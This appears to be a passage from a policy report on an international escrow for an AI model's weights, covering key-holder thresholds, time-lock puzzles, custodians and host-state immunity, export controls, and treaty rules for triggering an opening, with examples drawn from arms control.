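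Suppose that three of the five holders belong to one alliance and always act together, with a 10 percent chance that the alliance is compromised. The chance of an improper opening under 3 of 5 is then 10 percent, nearly 12 times the figure for independent holders. If only two holders are allied, the chance still rises to about 2.8 percent. Shared risks also reduce availability, since a war or a common hardware fault could remove several holders at once.

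Key holders aren't independent just because equal numbers of them favor each state. If two of the five always side with State A and two with State B, the fifth alone decides whether to open the escrow whenever the states disagree, so the escrow is no safer than one with a single custodian.

### The accused state's share

The hardest question is whether opening the deposit should require State A's own share. If it does, State A can block any opening it dislikes. If it doesn't, the other parties can open the deposit even when State A has done nothing wrong. No threshold solves this problem, because the same shares open the deposit whether or not an accusation against State A is true.

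Suppose the holders are State A, State B and three neutral parties, with a threshold of 3 of 5. In a dispute, State A withholds its share and State B offers its own, so State B needs two of the three neutral holders. At the earlier rates, a justified opening has a 0.7 percent chance of failing because too few neutral holders are available, and State B has a 2.8 percent chance of being able to open the deposit improperly because enough of them are compromised. With a threshold of 4 of 5, State B would need all three neutral holders, which would cut the risk of an improper opening to 0.1 percent but raise the chance that a justified opening fails to 14 percent.

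Bloc quotas are an alternative. The cluster divides the key into two halves, both required, and splits each half into shares under a 2 of 3 rule. Three allies of State A hold the shares of one half, and three allies of State B hold the shares of the other. State B and its allies then can't open the deposit without two of State A's allies, but any two of State A's allies can keep it shut by refusing. Quotas move the veto from State A to its allies, which helps only if those allies are sometimes willing to act against it.

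| Arrangement | Can State A block an opening? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State A's share is mandatory, with a penalty for refusing | Yes, if it accepts the penalty | State B may never see the evidence |
| State A, State B and three neutral holders, 3 of 5 | No | State B has to win over only two holders |
| Five neutral holders, 3 of 5 | No | Both states must trust enough of the same holders |
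| Bloc quotas | Not alone, but two of its friends can | Allies may obey the bloc's leader |

Five neutral holders are the best of these arrangements for M if the two states can find them. State A gives up its veto, and State B gets no head start. Each state could reject candidates it considered too close to the other. If the holders are independent, the risks are those in the threshold table, 0.12 percent for a failed opening and 0.86 percent for an improper one. If the states can agree on only three neutral holders, each state could also hold one share, and they would accept the higher risks.

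### Delay as a safeguard

A delay can partly compensate State A for losing its veto. The treaty could require the holders to announce a planned opening 30 days before they release anything, which would give State A time to contest the request and the holders time to reconsider. But three holders willing to open the escrow improperly would also be willing to ignore the waiting period.

Cryptography can make the wait harder to skip. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which hide a key behind a long series of calculations. The solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help much. The puzzle's creator can use a shortcut because they know the two prime factors of n.

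For example, suppose n = 77 and the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The creator knows that 77 = 7 x 11 and calculates (7 - 1) x (11 - 1) = 60. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. A real puzzle uses trillions of squarings and an n with hundreds of digits, and its creator must erase the factors afterward.

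The length of the delay is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of calculation on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialized hardware needed about two months. At that ratio, a puzzle that took an ordinary processor 30 days would delay a team with the specialized hardware by about a day and a half.

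Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, applied the idea to the kind of escrow that Clipper had proposed. They feared that an untrustworthy government might replace a trustworthy one and recover everybody's keys at once. Under their scheme, the user seals the key in a "time capsule" that takes a set amount of computation to open, and the trustees hold shares of the capsule. In their example, up to three of the five trustees may be dishonest, so four must combine their shares to reassemble the capsule. The authorities could then open a few capsules but would not have the computing power to open millions.

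Sharing the capsule rather than the key also prevents what Bellare and Goldwasser call early recovery. Shamir had suggested that users deposit all but a few bits of their keys and leave the authorities to find the rest by trial and error. In some later versions, officials could find the missing bits in advance, then recover the key as soon as they obtained the deposited part. When the trustees hold only shares of a capsule, officials have nothing to work on until enough trustees cooperate.

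Trustees also need to know that the capsule will let them recover the key. The user picks two random-looking numbers whose difference is the key, and seals one of them in the capsule. The trustees then ask at random to see either the unsealed number or the contents of the capsule, and check the answer against published values. Either number alone reveals nothing about the key. If there are five trustees, they repeat this 250 times with fresh numbers and capsules. To cheat undetected, the user would have to guess their requests in advance. Afterward, the trustees still have many unopened capsules, each of which can give them the key.

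An escrow with one deposit doesn't need protection against mass surveillance, and a great power has far more computing power than a police force. One of Bellare and Goldwasser's capsules uses a cipher with a short key, which the authorities find by trying every possible key. Many chips can share that work, so a search that would take one chip 30 days would take 16,000 chips less than three minutes. M would need a puzzle that can't be divided among chips.

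A capsule could, however, ease the dilemma over State A's share by letting State A delay an opening but not prevent it. Suppose opening the deposit requires State A's share and three shares from the neutral holders. The neutral holders also keep shares of a capsule containing a copy of State A's share. They can open the deposit at once if State A cooperates. If it refuses, they can reassemble the capsule and spend about a month solving it to recover the copy.

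State A may not know that somebody is solving such a puzzle. Three corrupt holders could pool their shares in secret and finish before State A had any reason to protest. A public waiting period gives clear warning but depends on the holders to obey it. For M, the announced 30 days should be the main safeguard, with a puzzle as a backstop. The two states would have to review the puzzle's length as hardware improved.

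## Choosing the custodian and securing immunity from the host state

The five neutral key holders need the encrypted files to open M, but they shouldn't keep those files themselves. A separate custodian has to store 2 terabytes of weights and at least 2 petabytes of checkpoints for years, and the storage site has to be in some country. Every government has authority over what is inside its borders (territorial jurisdiction), so the host state's courts can order a storage company to hand over a drive, and its police can take the drive if the company refuses.

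A host state that seized M's drives couldn't read them without three shares of the key. But it could keep them from State B, perhaps as a favor to State A, and then nobody could examine the evidence. The files therefore need legal protection mainly so that they stay available. The key shares need it to keep M secret, because a country that could force three key holders to hand over their shares would have the whole key.

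### Who could compel each custodian

An international organization is the most obvious custodian. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague polices the ban on chemical weapons. Both already handle confidential declarations from rival governments. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources in international institutions can already be verified, because such institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources.

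An international organization's members can compel it, though courts rarely can. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. The members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstaining. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, more than a year after he left office.

A neutral government has its own vaults and police, and foreign courts can't normally give it orders. However, its parliament can change the rules, and stronger countries can press it to do so. Swiss law protected bank secrecy when the United States pursued the Swiss bank UBS for helping Americans evade tax. In 2009 the Swiss government agreed to provide data on about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court blocked the handover in January 2010, so parliament approved the agreement in June, and the data went to the United States.

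A private escrow firm has the most relevant experience but the least legal protection, because any country where it has offices can give it orders. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud providers to produce data they control even when it is stored abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. A firm can also go bankrupt or be sold. Iron Mountain, whose levels of testing were a model for M's deposit, sold its software escrow business to NCC Group in 2021, which gave its customers a British custodian in place of an American one.

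Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host's police can't enter an embassy without consent, and the embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. But the convention doesn't protect a deposit from the state that runs the embassy. State A could take M home from its own embassy in a diplomatic bag. If the deposit were in State B's embassy, that state's intelligence service could copy the encrypted files and wait for somebody to find a flaw in the cipher.

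| Custodian | Who could compel it | Most suitable role for M |
|---|---|---|
| International organization | Its members, through votes, budgets and appointments | Storing the encrypted files |
| Neutral government | Its own courts and parliament, perhaps under foreign pressure | Hosting the store, or holding one key share |
| Private escrow firm | Its owners, and the authorities wherever it operates | Supplying equipment and technicians under supervision |
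| Embassy of State A or State B | The state it represents | Housing observers who check the seals |

The best custodian for M is a small international body that the treaty creates for this purpose. Its rules should prevent either state from dismissing its head unilaterally, and it should keep a second copy of the encrypted files in another country. If each host has a 5 percent chance of failing to produce the files when the key holders need them, a single site would fail in one opening in 20, while two sites that fail independently would both fail in one in 400. The extra copy adds little risk to M's secrecy, since a thief would still need the key.

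### How a headquarters agreement works

An international organization gets legal protection in a country through a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host gives up part of its territorial jurisdiction. The two best models for M are Austria's agreement with the IAEA (*The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria*, IAEA 1959) and the Netherlands' agreement with the OPCW, which the OPCW (1997) approved shortly after the organization was established.

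Suppose that M's developer owes money to a company in the host state, and the company asks a local court to seize M's drives. With an agreement like these two, the law would work as follows:

1. The host has made the agreement part of its own law. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that bind everyone take priority over conflicting statutes. British courts, by contrast, apply a treaty only after Parliament has legislated to give it effect.
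2. The custodian or the foreign ministry tells the court that the drives are immune. It doesn't matter that they belong to the developer, because both agreements cover property that the organization merely holds for its official functions.
3. The court dismisses the case. The custodian may waive its immunity and let a lawsuit proceed, but under both agreements even a waiver doesn't allow the court to seize anything.
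4. If the court gets this wrong and orders a seizure, its officers still can't enter the building without the permission of the custodian's head. The police have to guard the boundary against intruders.
5. If the host's government itself disputes the immunity, three arbitrators decide. Each side picks one, and these two pick the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses.

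In a similar case, a dispute with staff unions, an appeal court in The Hague set aside the immunity of the European Patent Office, which has a large branch nearby, in 2015. The justice minister told bailiffs not to enforce the judgment, and the Patent Office had to rely on that instruction until the Dutch supreme court restored its immunity in 2017.

Judges are more willing to respect immunity when people with a grievance have another way to resolve it. The European Court of Human Rights treated the existence of such an alternative as an important factor in a 1999 case about the European Space Agency. Both headquarters agreements require the organization to provide a way of settling contract disputes and claims against its immune staff, and M's custodian should provide one too.

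The two agreements differ in ways that matter for a deposit.

| | IAEA in Austria | OPCW in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by officials | Only with the head's consent | The same, but they may presume consent in a fire if they can't reach the head in time |
| Archives | Documents, films, recordings and similar records | The same, plus computer data |
| Immunity from lawsuits | All cases | All except vehicle accidents, injuries and deaths |
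| Staff who are local citizens | Only the immunity from lawsuits that Austria accepts under international law | Immunity for official acts, but no guarantee against arrest |
| Export restrictions | Austria exempts official goods | The Netherlands exempts official goods from restrictions imposed by the Dutch government |
| Time to agree on the third arbitrator | Six months | Two months |

Both agreements protect the organization if the host later changes its mind. Austria and the Netherlands each promised not to interfere with the organization's property, even through new legislation. The IAEA and the OPCW can make rules for their sites that override conflicting local law, and in a dispute these rules apply until the arbitrators decide. If Austria wants to take security precautions that affect its agreement, it has to settle them with the IAEA. The agreement lapses only if both sides consent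 or the IAEA moves its permanent headquarters out of Austria, so Austria can't end it alone.

### What the agreement can't stop

A host state can violate the immunity it has granted. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president, even though the Vienna Convention plainly forbade it. Mexico broke off relations and sued, but he was already in custody. Arbitrators could likewise order a host to return M's drives, but the order might come months after the host took them and couldn't undo any copying done in the meantime. The site has to rely on its physical defenses to resist an armed seizure.

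Immunity also depends on the organization's official functions. The OPCW is immune from lawsuits over its official activities, and its property is protected if it owns or holds that property for its functions under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the OPCW stored M as a favor to the two states, a Dutch court might decide that neither protection applied. The AI treaty should therefore make holding and opening deposits an official function of the custodian.

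The host's promises don't bind other countries. Any IAEA member can join a separate agreement on the agency's privileges and immunities. Its terms, printed in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), protect the agency's property and archives much as Austria does. The OPCW makes agreements with individual members, such as the one in Hungary's legal database, Nemzeti Jogszabálytár. M's escrow has two storage sites and five key holders, so it could need similar agreements with seven countries, plus any that the drives cross in transit.

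### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online and has reason to worry about an invasion that would cut it off from its records. It therefore keeps backups in a government data center in Luxembourg. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets chosen for backup there, including the population, land and business registries and the court system's files.

The ordinary law on embassies might not have covered servers, so Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to test the question in court. In its notes to Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, the government stresses that the data center isn't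 legally an embassy and that nobody who works there gets personal immunity.

Luxembourg treats the data as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg's authorities can't search or seize, and treats the equipment as immune from legal process. Officials can't enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or another dangerous emergency. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own, and the notes provide for physical security to NATO standards. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

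Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then give the data only to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg can't identify one, it must guard the data like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This rule would be useful if an occupying power set up a rival government and demanded the registries.

The data embassy works because Estonia is protecting its own data for its own benefit in a friendly country. If State A stored M under an identical treaty, M wouldn't be in escrow, because State A would control the building, the data and every visit. State A could refuse to let State B see M, and the host would have to support the refusal. M's host agreement can copy the protection of data and equipment, the notice period and the rule about representatives, but the rights have to belong to the custodian.

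### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, suitable for reactors but not for bombs, in Kazakhstan. It can release the uranium to a country whose nuclear power plants have lost their normal supply. This arrangement is much closer to M's, since the material sits in one state, belongs to an international body and leaves only under agreed conditions. World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* gives the reserve's capacity as 90 tonnes.

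Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) contains the legal terms of the host agreement it ratified. The uranium is in a warehouse at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. Kazakhstan licenses the plant's operator and provides guards, and Kazakh law applies except where the agreement overrides it. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage and covers the cost of buying and shipping the uranium.

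Kazakhstan's personnel may approach the uranium without the IAEA's consent for only three purposes: safety and security inspections required by regulation, the operator's agreed work, and emergencies. The operator must record each visit and report it to the IAEA. The IAEA can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, and Kazakhstan can escort the IAEA's staff. Each side can watch the other, which is what State A and State B would want at M's store.

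To receive uranium, a country must meet five criteria, which the IAEA lists as follows:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country can't get uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest report found that the country hadn't diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors isn't considering any issue about the country's compliance with inspections.
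- The country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the uranium.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board approved the criteria in advance, so it doesn't have to vote on each request, and members have less opportunity to retaliate against a country over past disputes. They could still interfere through the fourth criterion, by raising a complaint that puts the requesting country's record before the Board. The requesting country pays to restock the bank and agrees to use the uranium only as reactor fuel.

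The IAEA fuel bank is better evidence about storage than about contested openings. The IAEA can buy more uranium after a release, and the release helps the country that asks for it without hurting anyone else. When State B asks to open M, State A may lose valuable secrecy that it can't restore, so it has a reason to dispute every criterion.

It also took a long time. The Board approved the project in December 2010, the host agreement followed in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. Cornel Feruta, the agency's acting head, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* that it had never before undertaken a project of such legal, operational and logistical complexity. Part of the difficulty was that Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. M's custodian would need equally secure routes,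 because petabytes of checkpoints would travel by truck or plane.

The host agreement runs for ten years from January 31, 2017, and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. The fixed term is a weakness for M, since State A could wait for the host to lose interest. But whichever side breaks the agreement has to pay to move the bank abroad, which gives both sides a reason to comply.

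Running the bank has made Kazakhstan a candidate for more sensitive work. In May 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the country was prepared to take Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent if the United States and Iran agreed, according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Reveals Kazakhstan's Willingness to Take Iran's Nuclear Stockpile*. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it wasn't negotiating about nuclear matters at that stage, so the two governments had no agreement despite having a willing host.

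### Crypto AG and the limits of neutrality

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Many of its customers distrusted both sides in the Cold War and regarded Switzerland as a safe choice. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had the company sell machines with weakened ciphers to many governments, then read those governments' messages.

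The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018. American, German and Swiss journalists revealed the full story in 2020. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign owners since 1993 and had eventually benefited from the operation.

Most of the employees did not know who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the owners, so he could not have revealed them under questioning.

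A headquarters agreement wouldn't have helped Crypto AG's customers. It restrains the host state's officials from forcing their way in, but the CIA and the BND secretly owned the company. The customers had relied on Switzerland's reputation and had no good way to check the machines or find out who owned the company.

Every custodian, key holder and supplier should disclose who owns and funds it, and State A and State B should each be able to reject any of them. M's escrow already uses published ciphers, and both states' engineers can take apart a random sample of the storage and key devices. The states should treat a neutral country's assurances as a useful addition to these checks.

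### Orders from outside the host state

A custodian in a neutral country still depends on people and companies that other governments can pressure. For example, an employee who is a citizen of State A may have family there and go home on leave. State A could question or threaten the employee, and the host state's promise of immunity would have no force there.

Suppliers are at least as exposed. If three of the five key holders kept their shares on devices that one American company managed remotely, a single American order could reach enough shares to open M. Governments already worry about this kind of access. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* links China's distrust of Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute that followed a proposal by American lawmakers to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

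Sanctions can disable an institution without anyone entering its premises. The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague, like the OPCW, and has its own headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on its staff because of its investigations of Israel and the United States, neither of which is a member. His government sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month and several judges later. Americans may not provide them with money, goods or services. According to press reports, Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

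The Dutch government opposed the sanctions, but the agreement gave it no power over American companies. If State A imposed similar sanctions on M's custodian, the custodian might lose its bank, its software updates and the maintenance contract for its vault just as State B was asking for an opening. A European Union law forbids EU companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. A host could adopt a similar rule for the custodian, although a company with a large business in State A might prefer to break the host's law.

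A better remedy is for State A and State B, the countries most likely to interfere, to promise in the treaty not to use sanctions, disclosure orders or pressure on staff against the custodian. Third countries would not be bound by this promise, so the custodian also needs suppliers from several of them.

### Export controls on weights

State A's developer may need an export license to send M's weights to a foreign vault. In January 2025, the United States adopted a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

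That threshold happens to match the cap in the treaty covering M. If M's training used the declared 5 x 10^25 operations, an American developer could have moved the weights off its premises without a license. If State B is right that the training exceeded the cap, the developer would have needed a license to deposit the weights, which would be evidence against it.

Even after the end of the general rule, developers may still need a license to send weights abroad. The Commerce Department can require one by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025. Free Times reports that on June 12, 2026, the department ordered a global pause on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models as part of a wider push on export controls. This brief account from a minor outlet doesn't explain the order's terms or legal basis, so it doesn't show whether a developer needs a license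 to deposit a different model. An American developer in late 2026 should get a written answer from the department before depositing weights.

Free Times also describes the United States as the only country with export controls on AI models. But China has restricted the export of some AI technologies since 2020, including certain recommendation algorithms, and could add model weights to the list.

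Encrypting the weights would probably not exempt M's escrow from American export rules. Since 2016 those rules have generally not counted sending an encrypted file abroad as an export if the file is unclassified, the encryption is strong and unbroken from sender to recipient, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The escrow would probably fail the third condition, because its purpose is to give key shares to outsiders. Under a related rule, a person who hands over a key knowing that this will release controlled technology needs the same permission as for the technology itself, even if the key is 32 bytes and the file is 2 terabytes.

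The developer might therefore need separate permissions to ship the encrypted files, distribute the key shares, decrypt M in the host state, and show the contents to State B's examiners. Moving the drives from one host to another could require another. The host can't waive any of these requirements on State A's behalf. The Netherlands, for example, exempted the OPCW only from restrictions that the Dutch government imposes, so the exemption doesn't cover American rules and may not cover those of the European Union.

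A licensing office can also revoke a license, and State A could use a revocation to block an opening while claiming to respect the treaty. State A should therefore authorize all the steps in a statute before the treaty takes effect. It could still repeal the statute, but it would have to do so publicly, and State B could treat the repeal as a refusal to cooperate.

### A host agreement for Model M

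The agreement should be between the custodian and the host state, with State A and State B as additional parties so that either can enforce it. It would need at least these clauses:

1. **Function.** The host recognizes that storing M, and moving or opening it under the treaty, are official functions of the custodian.
2. **Coverage.** Protection extends to the encrypted files, key devices, computers, logs and backup copies, whoever owns them and wherever they are in the country.
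3. **Entry.** Nobody enters without the consent of the custodian's head. Firefighters may enter in an emergency but may not remove or switch on any drive, and the custodian tells both states about the visit within an hour.
4. **Immunity.** No court, official or new law can authorize a search or seizure of the deposit. The custodian can't waive this protection unless both states agree.
5. **Staff.** All staff, including the host's own citizens, have immunity for official acts and can't be arrested for refusing to reveal information about M.
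6. **Secret orders.** The host gives up any power to issue them to the custodian's staff, landlord or suppliers in connection with M.
7. **Ownership.** Suppliers disclose their owners and funders. Either state can reject a supplier, and both can inspect its equipment.
8. **Foreign orders and sanctions.** The custodian reports any foreign demand to both states within 24 hours. The host forbids local companies to obey it, and State A and State B exempt the custodian from their own sanctions and disclosure laws.
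9. **Export.** The deposit doesn't begin until State A has authorized every step from shipment to examination. The host lets the drives leave at any time without a license of its own.
10. **Seals.** The custodian, State A and State B each attach their own seals and cameras, and the host logs every visit by its officials.
11. **Services and money.** The store has the same priority for power and communications as the host's essential agencies. The two states pay two years of running costs in advance, into banks in different countries.
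12. **Disputes.** If the two sides can't agree on a third arbitrator within two months, the president of the International Court of Justice appoints one. The custodian's rules apply until the arbitrators decide.
13. **Ending.** The host must give at least 24 months' notice, and its obligations continue until the last drive has left. The drives then go to the second host state, and whichever party caused the move by breaking the agreement pays for it.

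## Writing the triggers and the rule for deciding

A year after the deposit, State B tells the treaty's governing council that M's training broke the cap. The drives are safe in the host state, and five neutral holders have shares of the key. For the holders to know whether to use their shares, the treaty has to specify which events can lead to an opening, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

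### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | Evidence that would establish it | Possible innocent explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or power anomaly | Meter readings, chip logs or satellite images that don't fit the declared run | Other work at the same site, or a faulty meter | Starts a decision |
| Missing report | No signed report by the deadline | A network failure or a cyberattack | Automatic, after a grace period |
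| Refused inspection | The inspectors' record of when and where staff turned them away | A safety problem, or a quarrel over one room | Automatic, after a grace period |
| Whistleblower's statement | A signed account with dates, file names or documents that others can check | A grudge, or an invention by a rival's spies | Starts a decision |
| Serious incident | Logs that link M to the harm | Another model caused it, or somebody misused M | Starts a decision |
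| Formal accusation | A written request that names the violation and the evidence for it | A mistake, or a wish to see M | Starts a decision |

A trigger is safe to automate if anyone can tell whether it has happened and the depositing party can easily prevent it. A missing report meets both conditions, since State A can prevent the trigger by filing the report. This trigger needs a grace period and a way to deliver the report on paper, or State B could cause it by attacking State A's network. A refused inspection nearly meets both conditions, and Panda (2026) notes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that nuclear safeguards already treat a refusal as noncompliance.

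A power anomaly is harder to interpret. Suppose each of the 16,000 chips that trained M draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The declared run then needed about 20 gigawatt-hours, and a run that reached the cap would have needed about 39. If the electricity company's bills show 45 gigawatt-hours, State A may have trained M for too long, or it may have used the other 25 to answer customers' questions. War on the Rocks notes that one cluster of chips can serve research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programs, so inspectors who try to separate these uses may learn about all of them.

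A whistleblower can be more precise. If an engineer says that training restarted in March from the 600th checkpoint, the examiners need only the logs and checkpoints from that month. But the treaty has to allow this kind of evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996) requires inspection requests to be based on data from its monitoring network or on technical information that states have lawfully collected, such as satellite images, so an engineer's word alone wouldn't qualify. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is broader and counts whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden chips.

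A serious incident is the weakest of the six triggers for M, because the two states agreed to use the deposit only to check the training compute. An attack carried out with M would justify opening the deposit only if M had shown abilities that seemed out of reach for a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations.

State A can also ask for an opening itself, to clear its name. Since State A bears most of the risk, the treaty can let it do so without a vote.

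### Three rules for deciding

Arms control treaties differ most in what happens when their members do nothing.

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

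The test-ban treaty reverses this, requiring at least 30 of the council's 51 members to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary giving the American reading of the treaty, describes a long disagreement between "red-light" states, which wanted inspections to proceed unless the council stopped them, and "green-light" states, some of which wanted a two-thirds vote before any inspection could start.

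The third rule comes from UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which in 2015 endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear program and lifted earlier UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions off. Otherwise they returned automatically, a mechanism known as "snapback".

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban inspection | Iran snapback |
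|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | Sanctions return |
| Votes needed to prevent that | 31 of 41 against | 30 of 51 in favor | 9 of 15 for continued relief, with no veto |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours | 30 days |
| Can the accuser vote? | No | No | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| Use so far | Never | Never, as the treaty isn't in force | Restored sanctions in 2025 |

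Timid or indifferent governments help the accuser under the chemical weapons rule, because 11 silent members are enough to let an inspection proceed. They help the accused under the test-ban rule, where 22 silent members are enough to prevent one.

Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China. If one accused the other and neither could vote, nobody would be left to decide, and the default would settle every dispute between them. Drafters of a treaty with such a small council would therefore have to choose the default carefully or add other members.

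### Snapback in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025. On September 19 the Security Council voted on a draft that would have continued sanctions relief. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. According to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025), the American, British and French votes amounted to a veto. The draft would have failed anyway because it had only four of the nine votes it needed, but any one of those vetoes would have blocked it even if all the other members had supported it.

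Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones. Their proposal for a six-month delay also failed in a Council vote the day before the sanctions returned, according to CFR (2025), the newsletter of the Council on Foreign Relations. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) describes snapback as a unique mechanism that other states cannot block.

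They could still dispute whether anyone had validly triggered it. Russia argued that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments. The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there was a significant breach. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after abandoning the deal, but most of the Council held that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant.

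A quarrel like this over M would put the key holders in a difficult position. Governments can disagree for years about whether sanctions are in force, with each applying its own view, but a key holder has to either release its share or withhold it. If State A called the trigger invalid and State B called it valid, the five holders might split, and the side with three of them would decide the outcome, whether or not it was right about the law.

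Snapback also required only an accusation and a failure to agree, not a finding that Iran had violated the deal. That may be tolerable for sanctions, which the Council can lift again, but it would be reckless for a model's weights, because nobody can reverse the opening of an escrow. Snapback hurt inspections as well. Iran responded by saying it would suspend a September 9 arrangement to restart cooperation with the IAEA, which had wanted access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

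### Why nobody has used the chemical challenge

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997, although its voting rule strongly favors the accuser. The rule can't explain the lack of requests, because no request has ever reached a vote.

Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), whose subtitle describes such a request as "uncharted territory". Russia protected the Syrian government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, writes that some members of the OPCW were unwilling to challenge Moscow (FDD, 2021). An accuser has to antagonize a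 great power in public, while every member benefits from the inspection whether or not it joined the accusation.

There are probably other reasons. States had easier ways to investigate, and in Syria the OPCW already had a fact-finding mission, which went to Douma that month. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps the accused, even if the accused moved the evidence before inspectors arrived. To justify a request, a government may have to reveal how it learned of the violation. It may also expect a challenge to one of its own military sites in return.

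Governments have been more willing to ask questions. Under the convention, a member must answer a request for clarification within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this rule to ask Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own. The test-ban treaty allows only 48 hours for an answer. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) finds that the treaty's clarification procedure has received far less attention than its sensors and inspections.

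All of this would apply to M. State B is powerful enough to accuse State A, but a smaller country with better evidence might keep quiet. State B might also hesitate if it expected State A to demand one of State B's models in return.

### Alarms that need no accuser

One remedy is for an instrument's readings to serve as the accusation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes this for a future AI treaty. The proposal came out of a research event in April 2026 and draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in 47 percent of cases, and treaties between two states did so in 5 percent. Institutional inspectors also relied far more on remote monitoring.

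Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organization that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would visit the largest facilities routinely. An unusual pattern of compute use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a state's request. They argue that verification shouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to accuse, because states tend not to use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron.

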